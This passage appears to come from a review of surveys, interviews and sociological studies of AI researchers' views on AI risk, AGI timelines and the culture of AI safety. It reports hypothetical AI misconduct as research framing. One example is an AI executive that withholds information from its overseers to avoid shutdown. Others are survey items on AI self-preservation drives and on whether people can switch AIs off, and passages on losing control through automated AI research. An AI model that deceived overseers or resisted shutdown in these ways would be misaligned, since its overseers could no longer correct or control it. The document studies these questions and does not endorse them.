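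Few people make this kind of calculation when a questionnaire asks what worries them. They are more likely to write the first thing that comes to mind, which could be something they read that morning or a problem in their own work. The AI Impacts question mentions extinction and future advances, whereas UCL's question mentions neither. An open-ended question avoids suggesting answers, but it also misses concerns that respondents take seriously but don't think of at the time.

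Timing does not explain the difference either. UCL collected its answers between the AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024, and both of those surveys had a median of at least 5%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The example shows only that the two results can fit together. Nobody asked the UCL respondents for a probability, and they may have given a lower one than AI Impacts' respondents did. Better evidence comes from asking the same people both kinds of question, as the online publication Cybernews did in October 2026. More than four in ten of the 103 AI researchers in its poll gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century a chance of at least 10%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But when asked to choose the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% of all respondents chose human misuse and only 20.4% chose AI systems that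 pursue the wrong aims. Even this comparison is imperfect, because some who gave a chance of at least 10% may have been thinking of a catastrophe caused by misuse, such as an attack with an AI-designed weapon.

Experts can also see a serious chance of catastrophe from many types of AI risk. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 types of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. An expert who agrees with all 18 judgements can still name only one risk when asked for their main worry.

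The 3.4% figure from the UCL survey is good evidence that AI researchers as a group are not preoccupied with extinction, but it is almost no evidence that they consider extinction very unlikely.

### People who think AGI is inevitable

Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest did neither. As Tech Brew points out, the question gave no date, so someone who expects AGI next year and someone who expects it in 300 years could both agree.

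Twenty-nine percent of respondents wanted AI to advance as quickly as possible, and about four in ten did not. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were significantly more likely to want this rapid progress. They were also more likely than those who didn't think so to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% compared with 1%), but less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%).

Enthusiasm and fear can go together because both make more sense for someone who expects AI to become very powerful. A researcher who regards AI as overhyped statistics has little reason to hurry it along or to fear that it will take over. Chloe, the invented critic of oversold systems, would probably have written in "hype" as her concern.

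The people who want fast progress and the people who fear extinction may still be different people. Only one in twenty of those who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, so the rest could easily account for all of the enthusiasm. A survey team has to look at each person's answers together to find out how many people see both great promise and great danger.

### How many researchers see both high risks and high benefits

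Respondents to the early 2022 survey of US-based AI scientists judged how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects on society. Bao used a statistical method to look for groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers. Averages would hide such groups, because a person who expects both very good and very bad effects can have the same overall score as a person who expects hardly any effects.

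Bao and two co-authors published the comparison with the public in 2025. O’Donovan and colleagues give its results for 2,352 scientists:

| Group | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and was twice the size of the group that was simply positive. The label "ambiguous" presumably describes people whose answers were mostly near the middle.

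If "positive" means high benefits with low risks and "sceptical" means the reverse, the table also shows that scientists and the public differ mainly on benefits. Among scientists, 61.5% expected high benefits (ambivalent plus positive), compared with 25.6% of the public, a gap of 36 percentage points. For high risks (ambivalent plus sceptical), the figures were 50.4% and 46.5%, a gap of only four points. This fits Bao's conclusion that the two groups see similar levels of risk but scientists see more benefit. UCL found much the same pattern two years later, with a different sample and different questions.

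It is therefore hard to argue that AI scientists are optimistic because they overlook the dangers. They may understand better what AI can do, or they may be too fond of their own field, but an opinion survey can't show which.

The questions covered AI's effects on society in general, so a scientist counted as ambivalent isn't necessarily afraid of losing control. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also put many people out of work would be in the same group as Ben, who thinks his own models may escape.

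### Pew's comparison of experts and the American public

The Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the sample is broader than AI Impacts' and probably includes some of the people whose absence Margaret Mitchell criticised. Pew did not weight the answers, so the results describe only the people who replied.

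In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, the two groups stand further apart than in the other surveys:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 23% |

Here the groups disagree about harm as well as benefit, probably because the question is about respondents' own lives. An AI expert with a well-paid job can expect to gain from AI while believing that it will hurt many other people. An office worker may share that view of AI and still give the opposite answer because she expects to be among the people it hurts.

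The groups were closer on some public issues. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, who wrote Pew's report, found that both were sceptical about AI's role in news and elections and that both wanted more regulation. The experts wanted more control over the technology even though they were optimistic about it.

### What members of the AAAI would put first

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members what they want the field to aim for. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, worked on a report about the future of AI research from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AAAI also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 53% in North America, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

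Of these respondents, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This is some evidence that AI researchers are not racing to build a mind regardless of the risk. But the first option is easy to choose, because few people would say they want an unacceptable risk. Someone who hopes to build safe AGI could pick either answer, so the result doesn't show that 77% oppose building it.

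In the association's survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, while half of UCL's respondents called AGI inevitable. A researcher can believe both if she expects somebody to find a better approach eventually. She may be proud of the field's prospects and relaxed about today's models. LeCun holds this kind of view.

### A poll taken after the events of 2026

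Every survey in this section except the Cybernews poll and MIT's study closed well before the events of 2026. Pew collected its answers in 2024, and the scientists Bao surveyed answered before ChatGPT existed. UCL's paper is dated March 2026, which can make its findings look newer than they are.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

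Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, less than three weeks after the heads of rival laboratories called for slower development. All the respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

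Almost half of respondents (48.5%) expected AI to have a good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29.1% expected a bad one. But 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 36.3% did not call the risk plausible, so at least 12% of the sample both expected a good outcome and found the risk plausible. The real share is probably larger, and their ambivalence is about advanced AI specifically.

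Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted to halt it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep its current pace. The first two groups make up the "more than half" that Sandle reported. Not all of them expected AI to be bad for humanity, since fewer than three in ten respondents did.

The respondents also disagreed about how far the technology had come. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists. When asked about current methods, 19.4% said they are sufficient to reach AGI, 26.2% thought they might be, and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least three people therefore apparently believed that AGI exists but did not agree that current methods are enough to build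 it. The AAAI survey found more doubt about current methods, though it asked different people a differently worded question.

The poll is too small for precise conclusions. Even in a random sample of 103 people, a result of 55% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the share of researchers who want to slow or pause development could be from about 45% to 65%. The lead of human misuse (39 people) over structural problems such as concentrated power (29) could also be due to chance. The margin of error doesn't account for non-response bias.

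Cybernews is also a commercial publisher, and alarming results bring it readers, so there is reason for caution about which results it puts in its headlines. But it had no obvious interest in finding that half of the researchers expect AI to turn out well.

The poll is valuable because its respondents knew about the break-in and the September warnings, but it is hard to interpret because they had also just lived through weeks of frightening news. Repeating the poll in a quieter month would help show how much of their concern was a lasting change of mind.

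## Why researchers disagree: studies of their beliefs and reasons

Polls can show that some researchers fear losing control of AI and others don't, but they rarely show why people with similar training disagree. A few studies have looked for the reasons by interviewing researchers at length, asking about the beliefs behind their views, or giving them arguments and checking whether they changed their minds.

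### Objections from before ChatGPT

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ninety-two of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. About two thirds worked in universities, and doctoral students were the largest group.

The interviews covered two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The shutdown argument was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. One example was an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. It notices that some plans fail because people shut it down, so it leaves information out of the one-page memo it gives them.

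Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. Fifty-five also called the shutdown argument valid at some point, and 36 never did. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another.

People who rejected the alignment argument often said that engineers would solve such problems during normal development, or that testing would catch them before release. Some thought nobody would give a powerful system such a badly designed goal. Others said that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, or that humans also fail to do what other people want. The main replies to the shutdown argument were that designers would avoid creating the incentive and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen people said they worried more about misuse.

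Most of these objections are predictions about how careful people will be, and LeCun still defends a version of them. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the more confident predictions.

Researchers' specialties also seemed to matter. About 57% of the computer vision researchers rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30% of those in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning researchers often see systems earn rewards in unintended ways, so the argument may describe something they already know from their work. But each group had only about 20 people, and vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

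Some people changed their minds as they talked. Nine of the 30 who said at some point that advanced AI would never happen also estimated when it might. When asked whether the interview had changed their mind about anything, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said yes. Five or six months later, 82 people answered a follow-up email. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new in their work because of it.

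These numbers probably overstate how persuadable researchers are. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced one kind of bias, but Gates says the response rate was very low and friendly people were more likely to respond. Interviewees who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds often weren't asked whether they had. The follow-up email also didn't include a question about which way people's beliefs had moved. People who had rejected the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often than people who had accepted it, and some of them may have become more confident in their objections.

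### Nine beliefs

Field based a questionnaire on 42 of Gates's interview transcripts. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, then turned the nine most common into statements people could agree or disagree with.

The researcher who ran the survey emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where he was doing the project, so they may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

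The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average agreement on Field's scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
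| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

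On the sudden route to losing control, the groups had similar views about whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but very different views about whether people can always turn it off. The average academic leaned slightly towards expecting AI to try to protect itself, but was much less sure than the safety researchers that this would stop people from turning it off.

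Safety researchers were also more confident that existing methods could lead to AGI, which is a reason to worry about it now. Researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough first can leave the problem for later.

At least 20% of respondents thought both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second.

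### Tools and agents

Field then looked at which answers went together. People who expected AIs to be tools without their own goals were more likely to say that risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. He calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. People with the contrasting view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", believe that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

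These clusters are beliefs that tend to go together, but the respondents themselves may not divide into two camps. Height and weight also go together, yet most people are somewhere between tall and heavy and short and light. For the five statements in the two clusters, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) was between 1.03 and 1.32. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if they had spread evenly across all five answers, so many people must have given moderate answers.

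Testing whether there are two camps would require grouping the respondents rather than the statements, as Bao did for AI scientists. Bao's largest group saw both high risks and high benefits, which doesn't fully match either of Field's views.

The respondents also said when they thought humanity should build AGI:

| | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
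|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |
| Safety researchers | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| All respondents | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |

Even the safety researchers wanted AGI eventually, but there were very few of them. Field's chart lists ten, but 25% of ten is not a whole number. The percentages for every group fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, so about 25 of the 111 respondents seem to have skipped the question. The 36% of people in industry who wanted AGI as fast as possible would then be five people.

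People who wanted AGI soon agreed more with the statement about turning AIs off, rating it 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. People who think they might not be able to stop a machine have reason to be in less of a hurry to build it. But people may also reason in the other direction, and find it easier to believe that AGI could be turned off because they want it.

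### Does knowing the arguments cause concern?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. He bases this on questions about how well people knew various concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals would lead a system to seek power and self-preservation.

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but his tables show that this is a mistake: 21% is the share who knew the concept "well" or "a fair amount". About 16% more knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the share could have been much higher. Still, most of the experts knew little or nothing about this central argument for worrying.

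People who knew the four safety concepts better were somewhat less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. The strongest correlation was −0.30, between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people can always turn AIs off. Differences in that familiarity account for about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four concepts, was even more weakly correlated with people's beliefs.

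The safety researchers may explain part of the pattern. Another concept on the list was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. There were probably about 20 people in the first group, which would mean that three of them agreed. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their answers averaged 1.29, which is too low to include a 4 or a 5. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the gap from 26 percentage points to 18.

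Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether reading about these concepts makes people worry or worried people read more about them. The same problem applies to the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the risk. Researchers may also pick up both the concepts and the worry from their colleagues.

Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised statistical technique, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as those for the safety concepts. A sceptic could use it to reverse Field's explanation and argue that concern comes from not knowing enough machine learning, but that argument would be just as weak as Field's.

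An experiment can do better, because giving people information at random rules out the possibility that they sought it out. Field ran a small one. Each participant rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell that summarises the alignment problem
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that deals mostly with technologies other than AI
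- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of very rapid progress in the near future
- a WIRED news article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a baseline

After reading, participants were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned, but neither change was statistically significant. The four texts had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most convincing.

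Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect a small change. The reading took less than five minutes, and people who answer the same questions twice in one sitting may want to keep their answers consistent. The experiment gives little reason to think that a short article can make a sceptic worry about AI, but it can't show the effect of reading about the subject for a year.

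Some of the written comments also cast doubt on the idea that sceptics just don't know the arguments. One person said a text offered no evidence and was "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that its author had extended a trend into the future without considering that progress might level off. These readers understood the argument but wanted better evidence for it.

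Longer contact doesn't guarantee agreement either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration, but neither moved far towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's limits.

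Many of Gates's interviewees had been much more open to persuasion, perhaps because many of them had hardly thought about advanced AI before, whereas the institute chose people because they disagreed. An argument has more effect on someone hearing it for the first time. This would also explain why survey results can change from year to year while the best-known researchers on each side keep making the same arguments.

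### Different forecasts or different values?

Better evidence about AI would not bring the two sides together if they wanted different things. To find out whether they do, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's argument into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists to find the claims on which their arguments conflicted.

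On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from mistakes. LeCun thinks people will have time to develop countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure.

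The method can detect conflicts over values. In the podcast's discussions of AI companions, one guest described people who felt less lonely. Another accepted this but doubted that company from a machine was the good that people are looking for.

Still, the study may understate the role of values. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones, so the models had to infer many of the value premises. The result also depends on which researchers are compared. Sutton can imagine circumstances in which human extinction would be acceptable, so comparing him with Yampolskiy would have revealed a disagreement about values that forecasts could not settle.

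Podcast guests are also better known and more practised at arguing than most researchers. But Gates's interviews showed a similar pattern. People who thought advanced AI would ever arrive were more likely to accept both the alignment argument and the shutdown argument.

### Views inside and outside the laboratories

Researchers disagree about what will happen when AI systems take over the work of AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers who were likely to have thought about this question, out of 182 they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the participants included seven current and four former employees of frontier laboratories and nine academics.

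Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because they thought it would make other dangers arrive sooner. One laboratory researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it. Laboratory employees gave a similar warning a year later in *Pacing the Frontier*. Six people feared that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else.

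Far fewer of UCL's respondents named control of AI as their main worry, but they were a broad sample answering an open question. The interviewees had just spent much of an hour discussing automated research, and many were included because they had published on the subject or attended a workshop about it.

Many also expected companies to keep such systems to themselves, though Field and colleagues give two different figures for this. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected it. In the main text, 20 people gave a clear answer, of whom ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend. Even adding those six to the ten gives only 16, so the safer reading is that more people expected secrecy than openness.

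Those who expected secrecy said that a company wouldn't want to help its competitors and would have better uses for scarce computing power. Those who expected a release pointed out that laboratories need revenue. Both groups were partly right, since by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were selling very capable models while keeping stronger ones unreleased.

Laboratory researchers and academics disagreed about how easily AI could automate research. Most of the laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles and doubted that growth would become explosive. One doctoral student argued that language models couldn't come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But the same student expected AI to find much more efficient ways to train models within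 a year or two, so the gap between the two groups was smaller than it first appears.

The interviewees explained the split in several ways. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched AI improve year after year and had seen the sceptics' arguments prove false. Laboratory staff also discuss the subject regularly, and their managers encourage it. In universities, one doctoral student said, anyone who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor added that academics tend to see criticism as a sign of knowledge.

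Another explanation is that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at AI laboratories. Companies that depend on investors also have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

As with the safety leaders' high estimates, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from what people have learned and how much from who chose the job. A study could separate the two by surveying researchers before they join a laboratory and again a year later, but nobody seems to have done this.

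Progress in 2026 has supported the laboratory view, at least on speed. It is still unclear whether growth will become explosive, since 11 of the interviewees thought computing power might limit it.

The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view. Ten of the 25 participants were recruited through personal connections or referrals from other participants, though Field and colleagues asked for referrals to people who might disagree, which should have widened the range of opinions. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers. Claude read the transcripts and assigned each person a position for the charts comparing views on risk, secrecy and the path to automation. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under discussion, and Field and colleagues do not report having a second human coder check its choices.

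Twenty-two of the interviews covered what evidence or milestones to watch for. A professor suggested 10,000 lines of AI-written code without an error. A laboratory researcher was waiting for AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and a researcher at another large technology company wanted to see models judge research ideas well in fields they hadn't trained on. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they change their minds when AI passes the tests they chose.

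## Sociological studies of the field

People seldom give interviewers reasons for views that everyone around them takes for granted. For example, a doctoral student might join a laboratory where all her colleagues expect AGI within a few years. They plan their projects around this expectation without arguing for it in front of her, and after a year she plans hers around it too. A survey could record when she expects AGI but not how she came to that view.

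Sociologists and anthropologists use several methods to study how AI researchers form their views. Ethnographers spend months or years with a group and compare what its members do with what they say they do. Others read the group's books, papers and forum posts to trace where its ideas came from. Network analysts map who writes papers with whom. Their maps show that people in AI safety and in AI ethics (the study of harms such as biased hiring software) mostly write with their own side, so the two groups rarely have to defend their priorities to each other.

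These methods are poor at counting. An ethnographer may know one laboratory extremely well and have no idea whether the next one is similar.

### Watching AI researchers at work

Diana Forsythe, an American anthropologist, began fieldwork in AI laboratories in 1986 and spent years working alongside the people she studied. They built expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with a specialist such as a doctor. After she died in 1997, colleagues collected her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us*.

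When Forsythe asked these researchers about their work, they talked about writing code. She saw them spend much of the day in meetings, answering email and raising money, but they didn't count that as real work. They made a similar omission in their programs, treating a doctor's knowledge as a set of rules in one person's head and overlooking what doctors learn from colleagues or pick up by habit.

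One project was a program to explain migraine to patients. Many newly diagnosed patients privately fear that they have a brain tumour, but the program didn't address that fear because its designers had started from what doctors thought patients should know. Nobody had decided to ignore the patients, so a questionnaire about the designers' attitudes would probably have missed the problem.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, studied how computers affected people's ideas about themselves. For *The Second Self* (1984), she observed and interviewed more than 400 people, about half of them children, over six years. Children debated whether electronic toys were alive, while AI researchers argued that the human mind is itself a kind of program. One researcher told her he had dreamed since childhood of building a robot with his own mind in it. These researchers saw AI as a theory of human beings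 as well as a branch of engineering, which helps explain why Minsky, who worked among them, could describe machines as our children without a sense of loss.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared such hopes with those in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He read popular books by Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others, and did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked. He found that the books follow the same pattern as the apocalypses, in which the present world is badly flawed, a new one is coming soon, and people will live on in it in perfected bodies. He also argued that the books' promises win prestige and money for robotics, but few of the roboticists he met gave them much thought.

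A forecast that resembles religious belief can still be correct, and the way to check it is to examine evidence about what it predicts.

### How a field grew up around existential risk

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied people who fear catastrophe from AI. Many of them are interested in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and in longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live centuries from now. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these overlapping circles have become one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

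The team began in 2022 by examining grants from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose business collapsed that year. It then examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. One day she notices that the community that influenced her decisions is also shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

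In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, asked people to list the four greatest influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's team was paying for. A quarter named university groups, and a fifth named the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy has an interest in showing that its money works, but the open question also let respondents name personal influences, and some named their partner.

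Forums can also favour established opinions without anyone intending it. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of discussion on LessWrong, describes how moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and how members' votes gain weight as they build a good record. If a veteran's vote counted five times as much as a newcomer's, ten veterans who liked a post would outweigh 40 newcomers who disliked it. Weighted voting keeps out careless writing, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to tell veterans they are wrong.

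In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described the people she had interviewed as mostly very earnest. Many didn't call themselves effective altruists, even when wearing the movement's T-shirts. Above all, they seemed to want people with whom they could discuss AI risk without stigma. She was much more critical of the field's institutions, which include charities, think tanks and polling organisations. She said they had first presented AI safety as a neglected problem, but that it now has plenty of money. She wants the field's leading figures to say what society stands to lose if they are wrong.

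Funders have also paid for work that challenges their views. Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI and received 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament report, in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than specialists did. That award suggests the community wants more than agreement. But Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the four activities that hold the field together, since even critics who enter must argue in the field's terms and persuade its judges.

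Some insiders share the worry about conformity. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that newcomers can leave an introductory conversation confused by the arguments but convinced of the conclusion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own institutions outside universities, safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims, because the field relies heavily on trust and reputation.

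Most sciences recruit through summer schools, favourite books and a few generous funders, so the existence of such a community is little evidence of whether its members are right. People outside it have also become concerned. Hinton and Bengio came to their concern from mainstream AI research, and many AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject saw some danger. The community probably has more influence on the higher risk estimates, such as those of the safety leaders, and on which danger people choose to work on.

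### The argument over AGI's ideological roots

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many companies want to build AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope to use technology to go beyond human biology or intelligence, and "rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong.

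Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, and that they grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent British eugenicist. They say that eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability persist among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid responsibility. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety tests for a defined task but not for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

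On this account, pride in AGI and fear of it both rest on the assumption that AGI will be almost all-powerful. Promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both draw attention away from people whom existing systems already harm.

Some of the personal links are easy to confirm. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Bostrom, the Oxford institute's founder, and Anders Sandberg, one of his first recruits, belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist group of the 1990s. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses embryo selection as one way to make people more intelligent.

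Members of the criticised movements have replied. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, argued in 2023, when the acronym was already circulating, that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores the many transhumanists on the political left. Ozy Brennan, a writer and effective altruist, objected in Asterisk in 2024 that the label groups together people who disagree deeply, including about whether to build AGI. Bostrom wrote in a January 2023 apology for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s that he does not support eugenics in the usual sense of the term.

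Brennan's objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the acronym to predict what people will do, because someone campaigning to halt AGI and someone racing to build it may have read the same books. Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing shared origins, and that churches with a common origin can also become enemies. Their claim is also narrower than it may seem. Globaia, an educational site with a digest of the paper, points out that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds every view.

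People can also use an idea without sharing the views of the person who developed it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers of every political opinion now use. Showing that the old prejudices still influence AGI research would require studying the current staff of AI companies, because the texts of a few founders and philosophers aren't sufficient evidence. A survey could ask laboratory staff why they took the work and whether they had already read any of the authors in question.

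That research might be hard to publish in the field's own journals. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Their special issue includes both this paper and the one by Ahmed and colleagues.

### Are the builders less certain?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who built these systems had some doubts about the official accuracy figures because they knew how many assumptions lay behind them. Officials who relied on or promoted the missiles but hadn't built them were much more confident. People committed to rival weapons, such as bombers, had the most doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among users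 and promoters the "certainty trough".

O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey of AI researchers fits this idea and that those closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their paper doesn't compare respondents by closeness, although it could have, since about 3,200 said their jobs mostly involved AI and about 230 said slightly or not at all. If those closest to the technology are less certain, the first group should have chosen "neither" more often than the second when asked whether AGI is inevitable.

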